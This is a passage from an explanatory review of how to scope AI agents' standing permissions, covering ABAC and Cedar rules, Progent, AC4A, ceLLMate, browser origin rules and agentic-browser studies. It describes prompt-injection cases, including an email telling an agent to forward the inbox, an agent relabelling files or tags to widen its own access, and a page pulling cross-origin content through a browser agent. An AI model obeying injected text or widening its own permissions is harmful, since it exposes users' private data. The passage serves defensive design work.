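| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |

MiniScope's cost formula would favour the first, because it allows fewer methods. An owner who worries more about damage than disclosure might prefer the second. Choosing by formula settles which risk matters more, and a user who sees only the result has no reason to suspect there was a choice. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the grant. That seems practical with two or three options, provided the prompt explains how they differ and doesn't just name the scopes.

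### Matching permissions to the meaning of a task

A plan may contain calls that the task doesn't need. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the agent's requests with the user's own words. A trusted proxy records the original task and passes it to the server that issues permissions. When the agent requests a tool, a language model on that server uses the task and the tool's description to decide whether the tool is appropriate. The agent receives a token for the approved tools only, and the permission is meant to end with the task.

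They tested this with GPT-4o on tasks that needed one, two or three tools, mixing the right tools with wrong ones. In their own test set, results fell quickly as tasks became more complex:

| Tools needed | Correct decisions | Needed tools approved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 99% |
| Two | 86% | 82% |
| Three | 72% | 57% |

The method usually errs by refusing something the agent needs. One refusal can stop a whole task, so the effect is worse than the last column suggests. If the model approves each needed tool 57% of the time and its decisions are independent, it will approve all three in only 0.57³, or about 19%, of tasks, and fail in the other 81%. El Helou and colleagues measured a similar false-negative rate of 78% for three-tool tasks once they combined the decisions. The model was also sometimes too permissive, as about a fifth of the tools it approved for these tasks were wrong.

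The wording of the tasks made a large difference. On a public dataset whose tasks often list the required actions one by one, GPT-4o approved 86% of the needed tools even when a task needed three. The harder tasks only implied what the agent would have to do. People often give instructions that way, so the lower figure for those tasks may be more relevant to everyday use, though GPT-4o is now old and a current model would probably do better.

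The scores of the three systems can't be compared directly because each study measured something different. Li and colleagues measured agreement with ConLeash's boundaries, and Zhu and colleagues measured agreement with an optimum that MiniScope finds by definition. El Helou and colleagues measured whether GPT-4o could recover the tools from which a language model had written each task. In their own test set, that model was also GPT-4o. Surapani and colleagues observe that the field has no agreed criteria for least privilege, and they want evaluations to count wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. MiniScope's simulated confirmations and ConLeash's small user study only begin to meet that standard.

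*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes not generalising from an approval at all. In its system, PAuth, a specific request authorises exactly the steps needed to carry it out, and no permission remains afterwards. For "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase", the permitted amount depends on the balance at that moment, which a fixed scope can't express. This approach suits a payment better than a continuing job such as filing invoices. It also depends on reading the request correctly. Surapani and colleagues warn that the wording may be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt could include more than the user intended.

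## Scoping by attributes instead of names

The rule for the Scans folder still applied when the hospital letters arrived, because it checked only a file's location. A permission can instead check the property the owner cares about, as long as that property is recorded for each file.

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) scopes permissions by attributes instead of names. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard account. It describes an attribute as a name with a value, such as `kind = bill`. An ABAC system decides each request by applying a policy to the attributes of the requester and the resource, and to current conditions, such as the time or threat level.

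In symbols, let A(x) be the current attribute values of x. When a requester s asks to perform an operation o on a resource r in circumstances e, the decision is

P(A(s), A(r), o, A(e)),

where the policy P returns either "allow" or "refuse". The requester and the resource enter the formula only through their attributes, so two files with the same labels always get the same answer. The operation enters as itself. The guide's abstract also mentions attributes of the operation, but Hu and colleagues explain later that an operation such as "read" has none, because its only attribute would be its own name.

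### Lists and roles as special cases

An access control list belongs to one resource and names everyone who may use it. The owner grants each person access before any request arrives, and they keep it until someone removes their name, so people tend to accumulate access over time. Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles, such as manager or analyst, and assigns people to the roles. This is easier to manage centrally, but roles work poorly for decisions that depend on several conditions. Suppose a hospital lets staff open medical records only if they are on site and have had recent privacy training. With roles alone, it needs a separate role for each combination of conditions, a problem known as "role explosion".

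Hu and colleagues treat both methods as special cases of ABAC, since a list tests only identity and a role system tests only role. A full ABAC rule can combine many attributes with "and", "or" and "not". One of their examples lets every nurse practitioner in a cardiology department view the records of heart patients. When the hospital hires another nurse practitioner and records her post and department, she gets access without any change to the rule. They count this as one of ABAC's main benefits, because a record's owner can give access to people the owner doesn't know. The rule also covers future records, which makes it a pattern-scoped grant.

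### One permission written two ways

In Claude Code's notation, the assistant's permission to read the household's scanned post is a path pattern, `Read(~/Scans/**)`. The owner could express her purpose more directly in Cedar, an open-source policy language developed at Amazon:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-assistant",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource
)
when {
  resource has kind && resource.kind == "bill" &&
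  resource has sensitivity &&
  resource.sensitivity == "ordinary" &&
  context.device == "home-computer"
};
```

The first part specifies the assistant and the action but not the resource. The conditions then require that the file have two labels and that the assistant be running on the home computer. The word `has` checks that a label exists before the rule reads its value.

Suppose the owner wants the assistant to read only ordinary bills. The table shows how both permissions apply to six files when the assistant runs on the home computer.

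| File | Folder | Labels | Covered by the path | Covered by the attributes | Should be covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bill | Scans | bill, ordinary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Water bill, misfiled | Downloads | bill, ordinary | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital letter | Scans | letter, private | Yes | No | No |
| Plumber's bill, unlabelled | Scans | None | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hospital letter, mislabelled | Scans | bill, ordinary | Yes | Yes | No |
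| Passport scan | Documents | identity, private | No | No | No |

The path pattern gives the right answer for three files and the attribute rule for four. A different set of files would change these counts but not the causes of error. The path pattern fails when a file's location doesn't match its content, and the attribute rule fails when a label is wrong or missing.

The attribute rule prevents people from widening the grant by moving files into Scans, but anyone who can label files can widen it. Someone also has to label every new file, which takes as many decisions as approving each one separately. Attributes save effort only if the labels already exist for another reason, several permissions can share them, or software assigns them.

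### Who may write the labels

Changing an attribute value changes later decisions without any edit to the rules, which Hu and colleagues present as an advantage. But if the assistant can edit labels, it can relabel a private letter as an ordinary bill and then read it, so its real authority extends to every file it can label. *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* (Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2019) therefore tells organisations to prevent requesters from manipulating a decision by modifying a resource's attributes. Similarly, employees shouldn't be able to change their own security clearance.

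Software can bind labels to a file with a digital signature, which reveals any later change to either. A signature doesn't show that a label was right to begin with, so the label's source also matters. In their 2019 guide, Hu and colleagues give self-reported attributes as an example of low confidence and attributes from the original source as an example of high confidence. A system can record each label's source and when someone last updated it, and its policy can test both. In the household, the word "invoice" in an email's subject line is self-reported, because the sender writes it. The Cedar rule could require a label that a member of the household has confirmed.

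The policy also has to handle files without labels. Cedar refuses a request unless a `permit` rule matches, so the assistant can't read the unlabelled plumber's bill, which is inconvenient but discloses nothing. A missing label is more dangerous in a prohibition. Suppose the owner allows everything in Scans and forbids files whose sensitivity is `private`. An unlabelled hospital letter doesn't match the prohibition, so the assistant can read it. If the `forbid` rule refers to the label without first using `has` to check that it exists, Cedar reports an error and ignores the rule, so the assistant can still read the letter. It is safer to forbid every file not labelled `ordinary`.

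Labels can also be out of date. A system may keep copies of them so that it can still make decisions when the original source is unavailable, but those copies may hold old values. The 2019 guide advises organisations to consider how often they refresh each attribute, and to prevent updates from arriving in the middle of a decision. Even a recent label may describe only part of a file. If someone scans the day's post into a single PDF, a label that is right for the electricity bill on the first page may be wrong for the hospital letter on the third.

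Cloud computing has used labels for access control for years. Amazon's cloud service lets customers attach tags, such as `environment = test`, to the machines they rent, and write permissions that depend on those tags. A company could let a maintenance agent restart every test machine, including those that its engineers create next month. If the agent could also edit tags, it could mark a production machine as a test machine and restart that too. Tagging requires its own permission, so the company can withhold it from the agent. The company can also restrict which tags and values someone may set. Permissions are safer when they require an acceptable value than when they exclude a dangerous one, because an untagged machine falls outside a grant for test machines but inside a grant for every machine whose tag is not `production`.

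### Trees of resource types

Attributes can also form a hierarchy, which lets one permission cover many narrower ones. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an access control system for agents that uses such hierarchies. A calendar's hierarchy might run from year to month to day. Each permission pairs a place in the hierarchy with an action and covers everything below that place, so permission to read June 2026 includes every day in that month. A question mark stands for any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` means January in every year.

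When the agent makes a call, code supplied by the application lists the permissions that the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted, one at a time, and allows the call only if nothing remains. Suppose the agent may read appointments in June 2026 and asks for those from 15 June to 15 July. If the application counts in whole months, the call needs permission for June and July. Subtracting June leaves July, so AC4A refuses the call and shows the user what is missing. It compares each action separately, so permission to read June's appointments doesn't let the agent create an event in June. An application may also err on the side of subtracting too little, which causes unnecessary refusals but doesn't give the agent extra access.

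The permission applies to the calendar, not to a particular tool, so it also works when the agent uses a browser. Before the agent sees a web page, AC4A covers the parts that the agent may not see or use.

A standing grant can also grow when an application adds to the tree. Sharma and Grossman consider a calendar application that later adds working hours as a new type of information below each day. Existing grants of access to a day then cover its working hours too. Sharma and Grossman present this as a benefit because existing permissions continue to work, but the agent can now read a kind of information that didn't exist when the user approved the grant. An application could put new types in a separate branch until the user has seen them, although some existing tasks might then need another approval.

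AC4A depends heavily on the mapping between the application and the tree. For web pages, a configuration file lists the elements that need permission, and every other element is visible by default. Sharma and Grossman consider this practical because most elements are headings, logos and navigation, but the default is risky for private pages. They wrote a working configuration for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's involvement, but acknowledge that such a file can become outdated when the page changes. If an entry no longer matches the appointments after a redesign, the agent can see them. They consider writing and maintaining these mappings AC4A's biggest practical limitation.

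Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A in two demonstrations. In one, it controlled access to the history of a simple game. In the other, an agent found a free date in Outlook, searched for flights on Expedia and tried to read a credit card from a payment wallet. With permission to read the June calendar, the agent could not read July or add an event in June. It could search for flights but needed separate new permissions to book a particular one and to read the card. AC4A worked as designed through both programming interfaces and web pages. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests themselves and report no success rates, so the demonstrations don't show how often the mappings would fail or how many permissions an ordinary user would have to manage.

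### Rules over a call's arguments

A policy in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions. The rules test the arguments of each tool call, so they can express a limit such as "purchases under $200". AC4A cannot easily do this, because its permissions don't compare values. Progent checks the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

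A language model writes the initial policy from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice requests a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes permission to read recent emails, look up Slack details and send Slack messages. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model restricts Slack messages to that account. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The policy doesn't allow the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent can still post the summary.

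An attacker might also deceive the model that writes the policy. Progent therefore checks each proposed change with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Let A(P) be all the tool calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that every call it allows was already allowed. Progent applies narrowings automatically. Anything else is an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds only one. The set of allowed calls can therefore never grow without approval, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

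Progent was tested on two collections of simulated tasks that include prompt injection. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten agent scenarios, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as before. In most of the tests, GPT-4o both acted as the agent and wrote the policies. The attacks that still succeeded on ASB mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

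These figures come from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. That assumption is sensible, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers refused, but it means monotonic confinement contributed little to the result. The initial policy, without any updates, already reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from writing narrow rules before the agent had read anything untrusted. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded.

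Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo expanded the agent's permissions. If that holds in ordinary use, people would have few expansions to review and might read them more carefully. However, the tests started with general rules that allowed harmless read-only tools, which probably reduced the number of expansions.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 study of agent security, objects that people make mistakes when they write Progent policies by hand, and that automatic updates still depend on a language model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver answers the second objection if someone reviews expansions carefully or the system refuses them all. With automatic approval, the model is again the only safeguard. Progent also can't prevent attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text that persuades a shopping agent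 to choose the attacker's product.

### Proving that a change adds nothing

The solver's check is an example of automated policy analysis, which is useful for any standing grant that someone may later edit. Suppose the household's owner changes the Cedar rule so that `kind` may be `bill` or `receipt`. Testing the new rule on the six files would reveal no difference, because none is labeled `receipt`. A solver searches all possible combinations of attributes for one that the new rule allows and the old one doesn't. It would find an ordinary receipt, and the owner could decide whether she wants the assistant to read receipts. If she had instead restricted the rule to bills from 2026, the solver would find no such combination, which would prove that the edit grants no new access.

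The proof also covers files that don't exist yet, which a review of existing files cannot do. Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough for this kind of analysis. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly recommends that larger organisations write permission rules as code, so that they can check the rules mathematically before using them.

However, the proof covers the rule, not the labels. If someone relabels a hospital letter as an ordinary bill, the covered set grows, but the solver has no rule change to check. Progent has the same gap because its set A(P) contains calls, not the resources they reach. In the email example, the policy lets the agent read the 20 most recent messages. That call stays the same while the messages change, and a stranger can add to them at any time. Monotonic confinement therefore doesn't stop the unreviewed part of a standing grant from growing.

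### When a model assigns the labels

Few households will label every file by hand, and most tools come without reliable labels for what they do. A language model could supply them. Yan, whose user study compared standing rules with individual approvals, also built a classifier for tools. It uses Claude Sonnet 5 to read a tool's name, description and input format, and then assigns three kinds of label:

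- what the tool can do, such as delete, send or spend
- whether it handles sensitive data, such as health or financial records
- whether it affects other people, money or the physical world

A user's rule, such as "never delete", then applies to every tool with the matching label, whoever made it.

To test the classifier, three people independently labelled 120 tools, chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes cases. Yan used 20 of them to refine the instructions and the other 100 for the test. The model's action labels matched the human labels exactly for 69.0% of the test tools. Agreement rose to 90.0% when missing or extra secondary labels didn't count as errors. Agreement was 77.8% for data sensitivity and 86.9% for outside effects.

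The model matched the action labels exactly for 72.5% of the 120 tools. Simpler methods did much worse, with 43.3% for searching for words such as "delete" and 16.7% for sorting tools into broad read, write and administrator permissions.

For a permission system, the direction of an error matters more than the overall score. Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The classifier missed 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. At that rate, if an assistant were connected to ten tools that can delete things, the user's "never delete" rule would miss 1.4 of them on average. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the missed share only to 11% and raised the share of unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold, so most mistakes were confident ones. The average household's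 tools may be easier to classify than this deliberately difficult set.

The labels were also unstable. Yan classified ten difficult and ten clear tools ten times each. Five of the difficult tools received different action labels in different runs, while the labels of the clear tools never changed. The system normally classifies a tool once and stores the result, so the user wouldn't notice this variation, but two households with the same tool and rule could get different protection. A stored label can also become outdated if the developer changes the tool.

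A more basic problem is that the tool's developer writes the name and description that the model reads, so these attributes are self-reported even when a capable model interprets them. Yan didn't test misleading descriptions or instructions hidden in them, and concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself. The classifier also labels each tool rather than each call, so it can't distinguish a harmless use of a general-purpose tool from a dangerous one.

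Model-assigned labels are much safer when they can only restrict a grant. If a model wrongly marks an electricity bill as private, the assistant fails to file it and the owner can correct the label, but if it marks a hospital letter as an ordinary bill, the assistant may read the letter before anyone notices. A system could apply Progent's principle to labels by automatically accepting a model's changes when they narrow the covered set and asking a person to confirm those that widen it. A person would still have to confirm the label on each new bill, unless it came from a source the owner already trusted, such as a signed message from the electricity company.

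### Attributes of the agent

The Cedar rule describes files by their attributes but still identifies the assistant by name. If the household replaces the assistant, the owner has to edit every rule that contains its name. *Intelligent AI Delegation* would base its default standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks on an agent's verifiable attributes, such as membership of an organisation, a current safety certification or a reputation score above some threshold. In Cedar, a condition such as `principal.certification == "current"` would replace the assistant's name, and any agent with a current certification could use the grant.

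In areas such as healthcare, an agent would get access only when needed and only for the length of the task, with human approval where appropriate. By that standard, an agent could have default permission to save a PDF in the Invoices folder, but probably not to read the Scans folder.

Of the three attributes, membership of an organisation is probably the easiest to verify, but it shows more about who is responsible for the agent than about how well the agent works. Reputation is easier to manipulate. One attacker can distort the scores by creating many agents that seem unrelated, and a dishonest client can falsely report that a competitor's agent failed. Even an accurate score may come from different work, and an agent that has filed thousands of invoices correctly may still fail to recognise a hospital letter.

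None of these attributes prevents prompt injection. A certified agent that follows an instruction in a fake invoice still has valid permissions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* cites this confused deputy problem as a reason for stricter controls on high-stakes access. The paper is a design proposal and includes no trial of how well the attributes predict an agent's behaviour.

Rules based on an agent's attributes also make it harder to trace responsibility, because many agents can satisfy the same rule. NIST's 2014 guide allows a program to be the requester if it acts for a person or organisation with the necessary authority. But Hu and colleagues warn that accountability may be lost unless the system records who made each request. For an AI agent, that record should include the version as well as the name, because a developer can replace the model behind an assistant without changing its name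 or certificate. A certification should therefore apply only to the version that the certifier tested, and the permission should stop matching when the version changes.

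## What browser permissions show about patterns

An attribute rule is only as reliable as its labels, which somebody usually has to maintain. Web browsers rely on where a page came from, an attribute that needs no labelling. Browser makers also have long experience with standing permissions, because they let extensions act on whole classes of websites.

### The origin

A web page can contain scripts, which are programs that run in the visitor's browser. If the visitor has her bank open in another tab, the browser must stop a stranger's script from reading it. It does this by comparing origins. An origin, as Barth (2011) defines it in *The Web Origin Concept*, has three parts:

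- the scheme, such as `https`
- the host, such as `example.com`
- the port, a number for one service on that host, which browsers fill in if the address omits it

Two pages share an origin only if their scheme, host and port all match. `https://example.com/bills` and `https://example.com/help` share an origin. `http://example.com` has a different origin because its scheme is different, and so does `https://www.example.com` because its host is different. Scripts can freely use other pages from their own origin but generally can't read pages from another. The scheme matters because someone who controls a network can alter an unencrypted `http` page on its way to the visitor. If the browser ignored the scheme, a script in the altered page could read the site's encrypted pages.

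The boundary works because the browser computes the origin from the address it used to fetch the page. A fraudulent page can copy the bank's name and logo, but not its origin. WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, part of the current HTML standard, calls origins the "fundamental currency" of web security.

An old feature, `document.domain`, let pages loosen the boundary. Pages on two subdomains could both set it to their shared parent domain and then read each other's content. This also made the browser ignore port numbers, which could expose one customer's pages to another's on a shared host. WHATWG tells developers to avoid the feature, and browser makers are slowly removing it.

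### Wider boundaries on a shared host

Many permissions use a wider boundary than the origin. In browsers, a "site" is the scheme plus the part of the domain name that somebody can register, so `www.example.com` and `login.example.com` belong to the same site. A subdomain wildcard such as `*.example.com` covers every host whose name ends that way. Both are convenient when one organisation runs all the hosts, but strangers often publish under one domain. Suppose Ana and Ben are strangers and a user approves Ana's page. The table shows whether that approval also covers Ben's page.

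| Where Ana and Ben publish | Approval by origin | Approval by site | Approval by subdomain wildcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| `people.example.edu/~ana` and `people.example.edu/~ben` | Covers Ben | Covers Ben | Covers Ben |
| `ana.github.io` and `ben.github.io` | Does not | Does not | Covers Ben |
| `ana.example.com` and `ben.example.com` | Does not | Covers Ben | Covers Ben |

The site boundary separates Ana from Ben in the second row only because `github.io` is on the Public Suffix List, which records the domains under which different people can register names. web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"* explains that no algorithm can identify these domains from their names alone. People maintain the list by hand in a text file, according to Braun's *Origins, Sites and other Terminologies*. A company that rents out subdomains can ask to be added, and until it is, browsers treat all its customers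 as one site. Because copies of the list differ between programs, Denicola warned developers in an edit to the standard for web addresses not to treat the list as "a hard security boundary".

In the first row, even a permission for a single origin covers too much. Barth gives a similar example of a university where every student's pages share one origin, and calls the size of an origin partly a historical accident. A permission for Ana's folder alone wouldn't solve the problem, because browsers don't isolate pages within an origin. A script in Ben's folder could usually get the same privilege through Ana's page. Barth therefore advises browser designers to give privileges to whole origins or not at all.

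The wildcard covers Ben in every row. `*.example.edu` would also cover the university's grading system and any host the university adds next year. Exact matching avoids this where a mistake would be serious, as with the return addresses in OAuth.

### What extensions may reach

A browser extension is a small program that a user adds to her browser, for example to block adverts or save articles. It can read and change pages while she is logged in, much as a browser agent can. Its developer uses match patterns to declare which hosts it needs to access. In Google's documentation for Chrome, a pattern has a scheme, a host and a path, and either of the first two can contain a wildcard. The special pattern `<all_urls>` covers every address with a permitted scheme. *Match patterns*, a page in Mozilla's MDN reference for developers, describes the same structure.

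Chrome requires a path in a host permission but ignores it, so a permission for `https://example.com/bills/*` covers everything on `example.com`. This is consistent with Barth's advice, but anyone who reads the pattern will probably think it covers less than it does.

Some extensions request access to every site because their developers can't predict where people will use them. Google gives the example of an extension that clips web pages. It needs a page only when the user clips it, but without a temporary permission it would have to request permanent access to every page. Chrome's `activeTab` permission gives the extension access to the current tab when the user clicks its button, chooses its menu item or presses its keyboard shortcut. The access ends when the user closes the tab or moves to another origin. Chromium's *Extension Permissions* says that Chrome never stores these temporary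 grants. An attacker who took over the extension would have to wait for the user to use it. Developers also have an incentive to choose `activeTab`, because Google shows no warning about it at installation.

At first only developers could make this choice. When Google announced a change for October 2018, gHacks' *Chrome 70 features option to restrict extension access* reported that users who disliked an extension's access to every site could only remove the extension. Google's *Install and manage extensions* now lists three settings for each extension: on select, on specific sites and on all sites. Microsoft offers almost the same choice in its Edge browser. The settings differ most in how they affect sites the user first visits after approving the extension.

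| What the user or developer chose | Access to a site first visited later |
|---|---|
| All sites | Immediate |
| A wildcard over subdomains | Immediate if the host's name fits the pattern |
| Specific sites | None until the user adds the site |
| When the user clicks | None until she clicks, and then only for that visit |

When a user limits an extension to specific sites, its list of hosts is fixed, but each host still describes a set of pages that can grow without her review. For example, if she approves her webmail in April, the extension can read a message that arrives in June.

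### Lists of trusted hosts

The history of Content Security Policy (CSP) shows how much can go wrong inside an approved host. CSP lets a website's owner restrict what its pages load, mainly to limit cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a script into somebody else's page and it runs with that page's authority. Site owners traditionally listed the hosts from which a page could load scripts, and the browser blocked scripts from anywhere else.

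Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, measured how well this worked. They searched a Google index of about 106 billion pages and found policies on nearly 1.7 million hosts. After removing duplicates, they had 26,011 policies, of which 94.72% gave no protection against cross-site scripting. The share was almost the same (94.68%) when they left out policies that had another purpose or only reported problems without blocking anything.

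Host lists were only one of the causes, because most of the policies also let the browser run any script written directly into the page, which defeats the protection no matter which hosts are listed. The 2,437 strict policies without that setting are a fairer test of the lists. About 51% of these still failed, and about 42% listed at least one host with content that an attacker could misuse to run a script. The hosts served this content without malicious intent, as part of ordinary features that were harmless until someone wrote a policy that relied on the host to serve only safe scripts. Their operators often had no reason to change them.

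Longer lists were less safe. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and at that length 94.8% of policies failed. If each host independently had a 22% chance of being unsafe, that would be enough to produce this result, since 1 − 0.78^12 ≈ 95%. But many policies listed the same popular hosts, and just ten hosts were enough to make 68% of all policies fail. Making those ten safe would have helped little, because 66% would still have failed due to other hosts on their lists.

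Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that site owners should mark individual scripts instead of listing hosts. The server puts a fresh random value, called a nonce, in the policy and on each of its own scripts, and the browser runs only scripts with that value. An attacker who inserts a script can't guess the nonce. Because scripts often load other scripts, Weichselbaum and colleagues also proposed a setting, `strict-dynamic`, that lets the browser run any script loaded by a marked one. This makes nonces practical for existing websites, but the owner has to trust her own scripts to load only safe ones.

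*Complex Security Policy*, a later study of 10,000 prominent domains by Roth, Barron and colleagues, found that lists that looked secure could also fail because a listed domain had expired or contained a typo. Both studies concern scripts, and their percentages don't measure how often an agent would come to harm. They are still relevant to agents because anyone who trusts a host trusts everything it serves.

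For an agent, that includes text. A webmail host serves messages from strangers, and a shop serves its customers' reviews. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* advises people to start with sites they trust and to avoid those with user-generated content from unknown sources. This is sensible, but it excludes much of what people would want a browser agent for. Nonces don't easily solve the problem either, because a browser can refuse to run an unmarked script and still show the page, whereas an agent that compares products has to read the reviews.

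### Per-site approval for browser agents

Claude in Chrome, the extension that lets Anthropic's Claude read and operate web pages, has permissions much like those of other extensions. On sites that need approval, users can choose "Allow this action" or "Always allow actions on this site", according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. They can review their approved sites in the settings and revoke any of them. Company administrators can restrict Claude to a list of sites or block particular ones, regardless of what users have approved.

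Even with a site grant, Claude asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation, and Anthropic prohibits it from making purchases or deleting anything permanently. These limits are an improvement on an extension's blanket permission to read and change a site. But Anthropic warns that Claude may take unintended actions anywhere on an approved website, and recommends site grants only for sites the user completely trusts. The guide doesn't define "site", so a user can't tell from it whether approving one host includes its subdomains.

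Many users may rarely see these buttons, because auto mode is the default in the newer side panel.

Google's agent in Chrome, Gemini, leaves less of the decision to the user. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a gating function that decides which origins are relevant to each task and does not read untrusted web content. The function sorts these origins into two sets. The agent can read pages from both sets but can click and type only on pages from the second. If a page contains a frame from an origin in neither set, such as an advert, the agent doesn't see that frame. The first version tracked only the origins where the agent may act.

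The agent asks the user before it opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical services, signs in with a saved password, or takes a consequential step such as a payment. Chrome tracks the sets of relevant sites separately for each session, so a site judged relevant today isn't automatically available next month. Gemini may start work on a site the user has never visited without asking her, if the gating function judges the site relevant and it isn't on the sensitive list. In Claude's manual mode, she would have to approve the site.

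### Permissions tied to web requests

No per-site permission can let an agent comment on a software project without also letting it delete the project, because both happen on the same host. Rules about clicks don't help, since a click at the same point on the screen might open a message or delete it. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CELLMATE*, instead check the requests that the browser sends to the website's server, because any action that changes something there has to send one. Their system, ceLLMate, works in five steps:

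1. The website's developers publish an agent sitemap, which gives each security-relevant request a name. On Amazon, for example, a certain request to the checkout address would have the name `PlaceOrder`.
2. The developers or another trusted party write policies that allow or deny the named actions, or allow them on a condition, such as a maximum price.
3. A language model chooses the websites and the smallest set of policies for the user's task. It sees only the task and the policy descriptions, so a malicious page can't influence it.
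4. The user confirms the selection or changes it.
5. A browser extension checks every request in the agent's session and refuses those that the policies don't allow. The permissions then stay fixed until the user changes them.

ceLLMate checks requests from the page's own scripts as well as those the agent causes, so it can allow some requests within an origin and block others. It can also limit how many times an agent does something. A policy that allows orders of up to $50 would let an agent place two orders of $49, so the user can also limit it to one order. Any standing grant that limits each use but not the total has this weakness.

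Meng and colleagues tested how well models choose policies for 209 tasks on shopping, travel and code-hosting websites. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each chose exactly the right set in at least 94% of tasks in every category. When they made mistakes, they sometimes chose too many policies and sometimes too few, and one model confused a wish list with a shopping cart. In 32 shopping tasks that also required a value such as a price limit, the models got both the policies and the values right 81% to 97% of the time.

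The ceLLMate paper tests enforcement with two tasks on GitLab, a code-hosting service: commenting on an issue and voting for it. Twelve scripts did what an attacker with complete control of the agent might do, such as deleting a project or creating a new access credential. ceLLMate blocked all 12. This confirms that enforcement doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour, but every attack needed an action that the policies did not allow. An agent with permission to comment could still post something private in a comment. Pages took 7.25% longer to load with 100 sitemap entries and 15% longer with 300, which would hardly be noticeable next to the time a model takes to choose its actions.

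The main obstacle is that website developers would have to write and maintain the sitemaps. Meng and colleagues wrote the 51 entries in their GitLab sitemap by hand. They say that if a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the user has only the protection she would have without ceLLMate. ceLLMate also rejects tasks that don't name a website, and so far it handles only single tasks. The designers of a standing version would have to decide whether a user's approval of a policy in April covers an action that developers add to the policy in June.

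### What an agent carries between sites

The comparison with browsers no longer holds once an agent has read pages from two origins. The browser can keep the pages' scripts apart, but the text of both pages is in the model's context. An extension with access to two sites can also move data between them, but its developer decided in advance what it would do, whereas text on one page may change what an agent does on the other.

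Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browser agents in January and February 2026. Four of them could read frames from a different origin than the page around them: ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. With Atlas, they showed that a page could use the agent to get content from another origin. They found no instruction that worked on the other three of these four, but those agents had the access that such an attack would need. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that in these browsers the separation between origins is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The products have changed since then, so the results may not describe current versions.

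Information can also cross without any injected instruction. The researchers made test pages saying that a person called Alice liked various animals. When they later asked Comet about all the animals she liked, it listed seven, drawn from past conversations and pages. Atlas and Gemini also carried chat history from one tab to another. An agent that reads a false telephone number on a fake bank page could therefore repeat it weeks later when the user asks for her bank's number, even if she never approved the page for any action.

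Per-site prompts don't show these connections. An agent that may read and write on n sites could carry data between them by n(n − 1) routes, or 90 for ten sites. Some of these routes may connect private data to a site where strangers can write, the dangerous combination from Meta's rule. Chrome's two sets would reduce the number. If the agent could read all ten sites but write on only two, 2 × 9 = 18 routes would remain. Even opening a page sends its address to a server, and an agent could put private information in that address, so Chrome lets the model write only addresses that are already public.

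Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend using a separate agent for each origin, recording where each piece of information came from, and limiting where it can go. They advise people not to use agentic browsers at all until browsers have better protection. Complete separation would be safer but would also rule out ordinary errands, such as reading a shopping list in Gmail and adding the items to an Amazon cart. Permission for that errand would ideally cover only moving that list from the message to the cart, but approving both sites allows far more. ceLLMate could limit what the agent does on each website, but it doesn't track whether information from one influenced a request to the other. ConLeash's boundaries come closer to the ideal permission because they record both a source and a destination, but its location classes would put Gmail and Amazon together under "the public internet".

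## Carrying a scoped grant in tokens and relationships

A browser agent uses pages where its user has already logged in. Other agents connect to a service directly, and the service needs evidence of what the user has allowed. In the invoice household, for example, the mail company can't see the permission rules on the owner's computer. The evidence is usually a token, a string of characters that the agent sends with each request. OAuth, the standard behind the scopes that MiniScope selects, defines how an agent gets a token.

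### OAuth in four steps

Suppose the owner connects the assistant to her mailbox:

1. **Request.** The assistant sends her browser to the mail company's authorization server, the program that issues tokens, with the names of the scopes it wants, such as `mail.read`.
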